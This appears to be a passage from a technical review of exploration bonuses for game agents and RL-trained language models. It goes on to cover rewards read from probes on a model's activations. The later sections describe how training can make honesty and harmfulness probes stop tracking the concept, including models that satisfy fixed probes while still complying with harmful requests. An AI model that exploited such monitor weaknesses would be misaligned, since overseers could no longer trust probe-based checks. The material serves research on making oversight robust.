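GowU scores close to the maximum of 112,000 in Pitfall, about the same as Go-Explore with position-based cells. In Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore with those cells still scores far higher than GowU.

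Scores are much lower without saved states. Among methods that don't use them, BYOL-Hindsight, which relies on a curiosity bonus, has the highest scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, except for Go-Explore with a learned return policy. That version of Go-Explore scored higher in both games, but it used position-based cells.

The games are harder still for an agent that plays one copy at a time and has little time to learn. Lintunen and Machado gave Wayfarer 200 million frames on each of ten difficult Atari games, a fiftieth of what Go-Explore's robustification used on most games. Wayfarer did better than the three other agents they compared in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. Its median score over the ten games was 0.69, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. In Pitfall, it learned to cross a deadly puddle and jump over holes, but none of the four agents finished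 with a score above zero.

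## Using bonuses and stored states with language models

Language models trained by reinforcement learning also have to explore, but they start with a far better policy than a game-playing agent does. A model that only writes text can return to an earlier state much more easily than such an agent can.

### Exploration when the agent writes text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. If the model can use tools, such as a search engine, the state also includes their output.

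In a common form of training, the model solves mathematics problems and a program checks its final answers. The reward is sparse because a solution can run to thousands of tokens before the model receives any reward. But the model has already learned from a huge amount of text and can solve many of the problems. Exploring means trying solutions it would otherwise rarely write.

Many researchers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model writes a group of responses to each problem, and each response gets an advantage

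A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

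GRPO learns no value estimate and normally trains on responses from the current model or a very recent one, so it largely avoids the delays that value estimates and replay buffers cause.

### How training narrows the answers

The usual measure of how widely a model explores is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. Training often raises pass@1 (ordinary accuracy) but lowers pass@k for large k, because the model concentrates on solutions it already finds easily.

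Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found this narrowing even on the training problems. They compared all the responses that two models wrote during training with an equal number from the same models before training. The models in training solved problems faster at first but had solved fewer by the end. They also gave fewer distinct answers to problems they had not yet solved. Since those problems provide no reward to learn from, Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing spread from the solved problems. The comparison is imperfect because the trained and untrained models leave different problems unsolved.

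### Counting final answers

Almost every response is new, so counting whole responses would be as useless as counting exact screen images. Final answers are much easier to count. Song and colleagues found that the untrained models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per problem on average, even over many attempts. They add a bonus of 1/√N to the advantage, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that problem. The update skips the answer's tokens so the model can't learn to collect the bonus by writing a different number at the end.

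This bonus helped the models solve more training problems, but it did not consistently improve their test results. A wrong answer is wrong every time, so a bonus for repeating it rewards a known mistake. Song and colleagues suspect that these repeats hurt test performance.

Their second version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, a new answer earns 0.5, the fourth occurrence earns nothing, and the hundredth is penalized by 0.4. Correct answers also become common, so this version drops the bonus whenever every answer in the group is correct. As they point out, subtracting a constant doesn't change the update on average. The benefit may come from the exception for all-correct groups or from the constant's effect on individual updates, and the experiments don't separate the two.

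A third version ignores history. Each response's reward drops by 1/n for every other response in its group of n that gives the same answer. Like Never Give Up's episodic bonus, this penalty doesn't fade over training.

The table gives average test results (in per cent) at the end of training on the harder of two main problem sets. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Training | Llama, pass@1 | Llama, pass@32 | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@32 |
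|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.6 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 58.0 |
| Count bonus | 20.8 | 38.8 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
| Count bonus minus 0.5 | 24.2 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 58.9 |
| Penalty for repeats in the group | 22.7 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 59.4 |

The bonuses improved Llama's pass@32 by reducing the loss of coverage late in training. None of them beat plain GRPO's peak of 47.4 per cent.

### Novelty in hidden states

Many tasks don't have short final answers to count. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, instead measure novelty in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. They average the last layer's hidden states over a response to get φ, then apply the same formula as E3B, φᵀC⁻¹φ. The hidden states come from a copy of the model frozen before training, so the features don't drift. C is computed from only the current group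 of responses, so the bonus doesn't fade over training either.

Suppose seven of eight responses have identical features and the eighth is at a distance of 1 from them. After subtracting the group's average, and with C starting as the identity matrix, the eighth response gets a bonus of 0.41 and the others get about 0.008 each. Tuyls and colleagues multiply the bonus by 0.01, so it seems negligible next to the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

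But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight responses are correct, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and the unusual one gets an advantage of +2.65 while the others get −0.38. These values are the same whether the bonus's weight is 0.01 or 1, so a bonus that had faded to a thousandth of its original size would have the same effect in such a group. If all eight responses were wrong, the model would be training only on the novelty of its mistakes. Tuyls and colleagues give no bonus in that case, because they found that giving one hurt performance.

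They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. With the bonus, 80 responses per problem were as likely to include a correct one as 256 from the same model trained with plain GRPO. The bonus largely prevented the loss of coverage at large k but slightly lowered results at small k. Each training step took about 1.37 times as long, because the frozen copy also had to process every response.

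### RND, for wrong answers or right ones

When the agent writes text, using RND also requires choosing which responses should earn the bonus. In *Navigate the Unknown*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025) give it only to wrong answers, to encourage exploration on problems the model can't yet solve. They add it after computing the advantages, so that it can't distort the comparison between right and wrong answers. But a bonus of 1 would still raise a wrong response's advantage in the two-out-of-eight example from −0.58 to +0.42, and training would make that response more likely.

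The predictor and target networks process each response as a whole. Processing every partial text instead would turn five responses of 253 to 701 tokens into 2,434 inputs, most of them short, and the predictor would be trained much less on long texts. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the bonus raised GRPO's accuracy from 67.1 to 71.3 per cent on an arithmetic puzzle, and from 80.8 to 82.5 per cent on school mathematics problems. Results on the school problems varied by about 1 percentage point between runs, so that gain is less certain.

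In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) give the bonus only to correct answers. When they gave it to all responses, training became unstable, because a model can earn the bonus by writing nonsense. Their version of RND uses hidden states from three depths of the model being trained. The predictor takes one training step each time the model does.

They first added this bonus to DAPO, a variant of GRPO. It made the responses more varied but slightly lowered accuracy on all three models they tested. It also lowered scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests below those of the untrained model. Punjwani and Goldblum argue that a reward for correct mathematics can't detect or repair damage to a model's other knowledge.

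### A separate model to explore

Like DeRL, ExpDis separates the explorer from the policy that has to score. The explorer trains on correctness plus the bonus. A filter then keeps the shortest acceptable correct solution to each problem, up to 500 solutions per round. A separate student first learns to imitate these solutions, then trains on correctness alone. The student never receives the bonus or inherits the explorer's weights.

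The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over five mathematics tests. Every row except the third uses 300 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 45.6 | 62.6 | 29.6 |
| DAPO with the bonus | 45.1 | 62.2 | 29.2 |
| DAPO for four times as long | 47.3 | 63.6 | 30.9 |
| ExpDis, one explorer and one round | 48.9 | 64.7 | 32.2 |
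| ExpDis, several explorers and rounds | 51.8 | 66.5 | 34.8 |

The full method also improved coverage. On Qwen3-1.7B, its pass@64 was 83.0 per cent, compared with 74.6 for DAPO and 74.4 for DAPO with the bonus.

The results don't show how much of this improvement is due to novelty. ExpDis also selects short solutions, has the student imitate them, and then trains it further. The selection and the further training both matter. On AIME 2024, the smallest model scored 52.8 per cent with both and 49.8 with neither, slightly below DAPO's 50.1. Punjwani and Goldblum list explorer weights from 0.25 to 2. A run with the weight at zero would show what the student gains from an explorer with no bonus.

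The novelty bonus's weight falls over four rounds from 0.75 to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25, which worked better than keeping it at 0.5. Each explorer also starts every round with new random networks as its predictor and target. This restores the bonus for familiar solutions, though at a lower weight each round.

The bonus uses the explorer's own hidden states, so it also has the problem that its features change during training. Tuyls and colleagues avoid this with their frozen copy. Neither study compares frozen and changing features under the same bonus, so the effect of this drift on exploration is unknown.

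### Restoring a text prefix

A model that only writes text can return exactly to any earlier point, because its state consists entirely of text. A program can store the first 200 tokens of a solution and put them back in the prompt. If the model instead had to reproduce those tokens by sampling, and gave each one a probability of 0.9, it would repeat the whole sequence about once in 1.4 billion attempts. Exact repetition is rarely necessary, though, because the same idea in different words usually works just as well.

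If the model has edited files or changed a database, the program must restore those as well as the text, which is possible in a sandbox that saves copies of its state. On a live website, an agent can't undo a purchase or restore earlier stock levels and prices. Replaying its clicks may lead to a different page or place the order twice. Such an agent has to choose actions that lead back to the state it wants, as Go-Explore does when it can't load saved states.

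In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) use restored prefixes for problems on which every response in the group is wrong. They split the failed solutions into steps and consider every partial solution as a place to restart. For each one, they calculate the average entropy of the model's token probabilities, which is low when the model is confident. They smooth these scores across similar partial solutions, choose the partial solution with the lowest score, and have the model continue from it in a later batch.

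A better starting point can help a lot. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time from the beginning and 5 per cent of the time from a particular prefix, the chance of at least one success in six attempts is 6 per cent from the beginning and 26 per cent from the prefix. But such a prefix is hard to find without knowing the answer. In a test with 600 prefixes from hard problems, the correlation between entropy and the chance of success was −0.23. This was stronger than for any of the 20 alternatives that Hu and colleagues tried, but still weak enough that choosing prefixes by entropy could select many poor ones.

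Training adjusts only the new tokens, so, unlike with the backward algorithm, a success doesn't directly teach the model to write the prefix.

Hu and colleagues also add a novelty bonus for correct solutions:

i = 1 − the highest similarity to a stored or neighbouring response

One method stores responses separately for each problem and compares them using a sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. An exact repeat gets no bonus, so the bonus can vanish after a single visit. The method adds the bonus after computing the advantages, so GRPO doesn't scale it back up as it shrinks.

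The table shows changes relative to GRPO, in percentage points, for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged over six mathematics tests.

| Added to GRPO | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts only | +0.9 | −1.2 |
| Novelty bonus only | +4.0 | +4.2 |
| Both | +4.9 | +6.8 |

Without the bonus, restarting slightly narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model kept restarting from similar prefixes, and that the bonus helped by supplying more varied ones. On a second model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron, combining restarts with the bonus raised pass@1 by only 1.0 point and pass@16 by 2.6 points.

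### Go-Explore with a language model in charge

A language model can also make the choices that Go-Explore leaves to fixed rules or chance. In *Intelligent Go-Explore*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2024) asked GPT-4 to choose a stored state, pick the actions to try from there, and judge whether a new state was interesting enough to keep. The program returns to a stored state by resetting the simulator. It also lists the actions already tried from each state so that the model can avoid repeating them.

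This method doesn't train any weights, so it has no curiosity reward that can fade and no policy that can forget a route. It stores what it learns in the archive and the prompt. Filtering the archive also keeps the prompt short. Without filtering, the archive grew about eight times as large in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions.

Lu and colleagues compared the method with agents that had the same number of steps but no archive. In the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, the method solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations. Reflexion, an agent that reviews its previous attempt before trying again, solved 83 per cent. In Coin Collector, a text game set in a maze of rooms, only the method with the archive found the coin.

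They also replaced parts of the method one at a time. The table shows success rates in per cent. The BabyAI task is to put one object next to another, and the Cooking Game is a text game.

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Random choice of stored state | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| No filtering of the archive | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| Random actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |
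| Go-Explore with visit counts | 38 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing good actions mattered most in all three tasks. The figures for BabyAI and the Cooking Game come from only 25 runs each, so smaller differences, such as the one between choosing states at random and not filtering the archive, could be due to chance. The comparison also puts ordinary Go-Explore at a disadvantage, because it had only 250 steps in BabyAI but normally uses millions or more.

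Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent without a simulator reset could return by following a past route included in its prompt. Their experiments all use the reset, so they don't show how often an agent would get lost on the way.

### Which failures have been measured?

None of these studies directly measures whether the bonus fades before the model has learned to use it. ExpDis comes closest by comparing weight schedules, but these change how much novelty counts, not how quickly solutions become familiar. Recording the raw bonus for a fixed set of solutions throughout training would show whether the bonus disappears too early.

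Experiments have shown that adding RND directly to DAPO does harm, but the moving target may not be the cause. A fixed reward for unusual solutions could also draw a model away from accurate ones. Researchers could isolate the effect of the moving target by freezing the predictor and the features for part of training while keeping the average bonus the same.

The best evidence for detachment in language models is Song and colleagues' finding that training on some problems can narrow the range of answers a model tries on problems it hasn't solved. This resembles the forgetting in the two-maze example, but the model was trained with plain GRPO, so there was no bonus to use up. Researchers can also still sample the lost answers from the saved starting model. A closer test would save promising partial solutions early in training and check later whether the model still reaches the same ideas by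 itself.

Derailment is still only an analogy for language models. Restarts alone should have helped Hu and colleagues more than they did if the main obstacle were returning to good partial solutions, although their method may often have chosen poor prefixes. Researchers could test for derailment by varying the randomness of sampling up to a known useful step, keeping it constant afterwards, and counting how often the model reaches that step. Web agents would be the most natural test case, because a wrong click can be much harder to undo than a badly worded sentence.

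## Rewards read from a model's own concepts while training changes them

Tuyls and colleagues used a language model's hidden states to measure how unusual a response is. Hidden states also contain information about meaning, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful, and some researchers now use that information to compute a reward. A reward for honesty, unlike a curiosity bonus, isn't supposed to fade, but training can still change it by altering the hidden states it depends on.

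### From activations to a reward

Researchers also call hidden states activations. A probe is a small classifier whose input is x, the list of activations for one token at one layer. To build a probe for honesty, researchers run honest and dishonest responses through the model, record the activations and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes the score

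w · x + b

where w contains one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. The score depends only on how far x extends in the direction of w, so the probe treats honesty as a direction in the space of activations.

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can find such directions without labelled examples. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from z. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, use a version that calculates

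z = TopK(Wx + c)

where W and c are learned and TopK sets all but the k largest entries to zero. Their main autoencoder has 12,288 entries, or features, of which 32 are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers work out what it represents by looking at the text on which it is most active.

A probe's score or a feature's activity can serve as a reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, estimate that probes cost about $3,800 to run over 300 training steps, while a large language model checking the same claims by web search would have cost about $344,000. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) argues for such rewards because a reward based only on text can't distinguish between internal processes that produce the same text. Its small reward model uses signals from the policy's attention layers to adjust the task reward.

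These rewards have the same structure as a curiosity bonus:

reward = readout(features(input))

A curiosity reward is computed from a prediction error or a count formula. A reward read from a model's own concepts is computed by applying a probe, or an autoencoder with one feature selected, to the model's activations. Either the activations or the tool that reads them can change while the policy learns. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using such tools throughout training and lists changes in what a model's components represent as an unsolved problem.

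### A concept that turns by 60 degrees

Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers. An honest response gives (1, 0), a dishonest one gives (0, 0), and the readout is w = (1, 0) with b = 0. The rewards are then 1 and 0.

Training now rotates the honesty direction by 60 degrees. An equally honest response gives

(cos 60°, sin 60°) = (0.5, 0.87)

and the old readout gives it a reward of 0.5. Half the signal has gone, although the response is as honest as before. A readout refitted to the new direction gives 1 again. After a rotation of 90 degrees the old readout would give nothing, and beyond that it would penalise honesty.

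If honesty is the only reward, halving the signal leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. But if the designer adds the honesty reward to a task reward, honesty counts half as much relative to the task. Halving the signal also makes noise a bigger problem. If unrelated details of the text add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the readout, the gap between honest and dishonest responses shrinks from two standard deviations to one.

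The readout can also start to respond to other concepts. Suppose the second number originally represented a confident tone, which had no effect on the reward. If tone rotates along with honesty, its direction changes from (0, 1) to (−0.87, 0.5). A response that is both honest and confident now gets 0.5 − 0.87 = −0.37, less than the 0 for a response that is neither. Training on this reward would discourage the model from giving honest answers confidently.

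*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) derives the same cosine rule for classification. The derivation assumes that the two classes form equal, round clouds of points and that rotation is the only change. The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance). By this rule, a rotation of 60 degrees would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.74.

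### How far do concepts move?

Du and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They pooled the activations from all 13 saved versions of the model, trained one autoencoder per layer on them, then froze these autoencoders. They did not train new ones for each version because the features would have come out in a different order every time.

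Overlap here is the number of features active in both versions of the model divided by the number active in either. Overlap with the original model fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716. If both versions have the same number of active features, an overlap of 0.716 means that about 83 per cent of the features active in one are also active in the other.

The changes were concentrated near the output. The largest change in a feature's average activity was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. The paper also lists much larger changes for individual features, up to 0.81, and doesn't explain the difference in scale. The comparison between layers is therefore more useful than the sizes of the changes.

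Most of the features that became more active represent formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas. About 86 per cent of the total increase came in the first 50 steps. If a concept reward followed the same pattern, a designer who refits the readout would need to do so most often at the start.

Du and colleagues describe the drift as small and gradual, but this is only partly reassuring for concept rewards. Their model was trained on correct answers, with no reward for any internal feature. They also measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer, while an honesty reward would usually depend on the answer.

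Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, can also affect some features much more than others. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) finds that training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematical reasoning mainly changed a small subset of its autoencoder features. An average over all features is therefore a poor measure of whether a particular concept has changed.

Tsatsos tested whether probes that detect harmful requests in four base models still work after further training. The probes were applied unchanged to two successors of each base model: a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's outputs, and the developer's chat model. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

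In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation between the classes, more than the 82 to 86 per cent that the cosine rule predicts. Movement at right angles to w does not change a probe's score, which may explain the difference. The 60-degree example probably exaggerates the loss in a real model, where a direction can turn in thousands of dimensions without affecting the readout.

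However, the probes' scores shifted even where their rankings held up. With the standard cut-off, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and 38 to 68 per cent when applied to the reasoning models. A uniform shift in scores does no harm under GRPO, but it would change a reward that depends on a fixed cut-off.

Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because those available had hardly changed. The cosine similarity between their activations and the base model's was at least 0.9998. Du and colleagues found a much lower overlap of 0.716, but the two measures aren't directly comparable. A few very large activation values can dominate the cosine similarity, while a small change can alter which 32 features are selected. The studies also used different models and training runs.

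Fixed probes have done worse in other tests. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) finds that fine-tuning a small set of weights often makes them unreliable, though probes differ widely. The activations usually still contain the information, but the probe no longer lines up with it. Realigning the new activations with the old ones can sometimes fix this without labelled data.

A failing probe doesn't prove that training has changed how the model represents the concept. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe scored 0.77 to 0.83 with the original prompt and 0.16 to 0.73 after researchers adapted the prompt to the task. Padding the prompt to the same length caused a similar drop. Reinforcement learning often changes the length and layout of responses, which may make a readout fail even if the concept's direction hasn't changed.

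### Reading from a frozen copy

The most reliable way to keep the reward from changing during training is to run each response through a frozen copy of the model, as Tuyls and colleagues did, and apply a fixed probe to the copy's activations. The same text then always gets the same reward, which satisfies the stability criterion for curiosity features. Freezing is also less of a drawback here than in a game, because a language model has already learned useful features before reinforcement learning starts.

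Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to reduce the model's hallucinations, or false claims. One pair of probes picks out claims that are likely to be false. The policy then writes a short text that keeps, retracts or corrects each claim. For retractions and corrections, separate probes use the frozen copy's activations to estimate the probability that the text deals with the error. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance.

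The full system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the policy making fewer false claims in the first place. Inserting corrections mid-response made the rest of the response more accurate, which contributed 35 points, and the corrections themselves contributed 13. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model produced roughly 31 per cent fewer hallucinations, so a large part of the improvement didn't require training on the probe reward.

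The reward probes worked about equally well on the trained policy's activations, although Prasad and colleagues checked this in only one run. The concepts may have changed very little. Computing the reward from the copy may also have protected them, because the reward then depended only on the text, not on the policy's own activations. Prasad and colleagues caution that longer training might give a different result.

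Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, also took their scores from the model before training. A small Gemma model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a probe selected the least and most toxic. They then trained the model to prefer the less toxic of the two. The share of toxic responses fell from 23 to 14 per cent, and to 11 per cent when an ordinary text classifier selected the pairs instead.

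Newly trained probes detected toxicity better after probe-based training (AUC 0.93) than after classifier-based training (0.77). Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning preferences based on a probe favours preserving the features that the probe uses. But they ran each experiment only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 14 and 11 per cent is only three responses.

A frozen copy requires extra computation, and it can't take account of anything the policy learns later. Suppose the policy learns during training that a medicine has been withdrawn, but the copy's activations still represent it as available. The copy could then give a high honesty reward to the false statement that the medicine is available, even though this contradicts what the policy has learned.

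More generally, the copy gives a sentence the same reward whether the policy wrote it by mistake or while its activations represented the truth, which loses much of the advantage of looking inside the policy. The copy can still judge the text with little compute, as it did for hallucinations.

### Refitting the readout

Researchers can refit a probe on the policy's own activations as training changes them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares refitting the probe with keeping it fixed. In both cases, the researchers passed gradients through the probe into the model instead of using the probe's score as an ordinary reward. They also penalised the model for departing too far from its original answers to harmless prompts.

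With fixed probes, the training loss reached zero while the models continued to comply with harmful requests. Harmful compliance fell substantially when the researchers refitted the probes after every update. Fitting a new probe from scratch each time gave similar results, so updating the probe mattered more than how the researchers did it.

Some refitted probes ended up about 90 degrees from their starting direction. By the cosine rule, the original readout would have kept none of the signal. This rotation is much larger than the one Tsatsos found after ordinary fine-tuning, although the two studies differ in models, data and how they measure direction. It suggests that training on a concept can move its readout much further than training for something else.

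The researchers also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for honesty. They tested whether the model contradicted its own earlier answers when a prompt pressured it to lie. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, and to 0.75 with several linear probes together. The test used 100 prompts, and the researchers chose which training step to analyse partly by the model's score on those prompts, so the true gain may be smaller.

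Refitting could in principle make a concept harder to detect, because training keeps acting on each new probe, but there was little sign of this. New probes trained after the experiments had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to those for the original models. However, harmfulness became harder to detect in some later layers when the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch after every update. The experiments lasted only 50 training steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, so they don't show what happens in long runs.

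Refitting the probe doesn't necessarily require new labels. In the harmfulness experiments, the researchers kept the same 1,500 labelled responses, ran them through the updated model and fitted the probe to the new activations. But these responses came from an existing dataset, so if the policy starts to write very differently, the refitted probe may work on the old responses and still misclassify the new ones.

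Fitting to recent responses also has a drawback. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) refits a small network after every policy update to predict the verifier's reward from the model's internal states. The network's training data come from several recent versions of the policy, so its predictions lag behind the current version, much as value estimates do in games. The paper relies on small policy updates to limit the lag, and regularly checks the predictions on only the newest states.

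Drift does less damage if the readout has a smaller role. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) updates a linear probe at every training step to predict the reward a response to a prompt will earn. The method then subtracts this prediction from the actual reward, much as GRPO subtracts the group's average. *SAEPO* (2026) uses a frozen autoencoder on the changing policy, but only to decide which tokens get more of the credit for a response. In both methods, a verifier still determines whether the answer is correct.

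### Training both together

*Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and the reward model together, updating both within each training step. Its reward model compares each response with a reference answer and, unlike a concept probe, doesn't read the policy's activations. The reward model can adapt to new kinds of response while the reference answer stays fixed. Most judgements about honesty or harm have no reference answer.

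*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) studies a simplified form of joint training. At each step, the features and reward are refitted to the policy's current responses, and the probability of every response y changes according to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × r(y))

where r(y) is its reward and β sets the size of the update. If two responses start at 50 per cent each, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 1, their probabilities become 73 and 27 per cent. They stop changing only when every response the policy still gives has the same reward. The paper concludes that joint training either keeps moving or settles at a point where the reward no longer ranks responses.

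A fixed reward would lead to the same kind of end point under this rule, so the result isn't unique to joint training. But a fixed reward still ranks responses the policy no longer produces, while a reward refitted only to current responses may lose that ranking. The rule also has no term that pulls the policy back towards its starting point. Methods such as Cooper include one, and with it the policy can stop changing while the reward still distinguishes between responses.

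| Arrangement | Does the reward for the same text change? | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy, fixed probe | No | A stable target | A second model to run, and no access to the policy's own activations |
| Changing policy, fixed probe | Yes | The simplest and cheapest setup | The probe may stop measuring the concept |
| Changing policy, refitted probe | Yes | The readout follows the concept | Repeated fitting, and labels that may not suit new responses |
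| Policy and reward model trained together | Yes | The reward adapts to new responses | The reward may lose its meaning without an outside reference |

A frozen copy is the safer starting point for a concept that shows in the text, because drift in the policy can't affect the reward. Refitting makes more sense when the reward has to depend on the policy's own information, for example to distinguish a lie from a mistake. Refitted probes did better than fixed probes on a changing policy, but none of these experiments compares a refitted probe with a frozen copy on the same model and concept.

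Designers can check for drift by setting aside labelled responses that they never use for fitting. They can periodically run these through the current policy and compare the original probe with a newly fitted one. If only the original probe has become less accurate, the concept is still readable but that probe is out of date. If the new probe also falls short of the original's initial accuracy, a linear probe may no longer be able to read the concept at that layer. The set should include recent responses of different lengths and formats, and people or an independent test must judge the model's behaviour separately.

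### Where the parallel with curiosity fails

A curiosity bonus should fall as a place becomes familiar, but a reward for honesty should not fall as the model gives more honest answers. If it drops merely for that reason, the readout is faulty. With GRPO, the reward still stops changing the model once every response in a group is equally honest, even though the reward itself stays high.

This also means a concept reward has no direct equivalent of detachment. Honest answers don't use up the reward, so the model doesn't have to go back through answers that have stopped earning reward to reach better ones. Training can still make the model forget how to give certain answers, but it will be rewarded for them if it finds them again, provided the readout still works.

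Errors caused by drift are also less likely to correct themselves in a reward read from a model's own concepts than in a curiosity bonus. When changed features make a familiar room look new to a curiosity agent, its visits train its predictor and the false bonus fades. A drifting honesty readout can keep rewarding the wrong responses indefinitely, because writing more of them provides no evidence about whether they are honest.

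An agent can calculate its own prediction error without outside help, but whether it is honest depends on facts that a score read from its concept of honesty doesn't contain. The score can therefore rise when the agent isn't honest. This can happen even if the readout is perfectly stable, because it can consistently measure the wrong thing.
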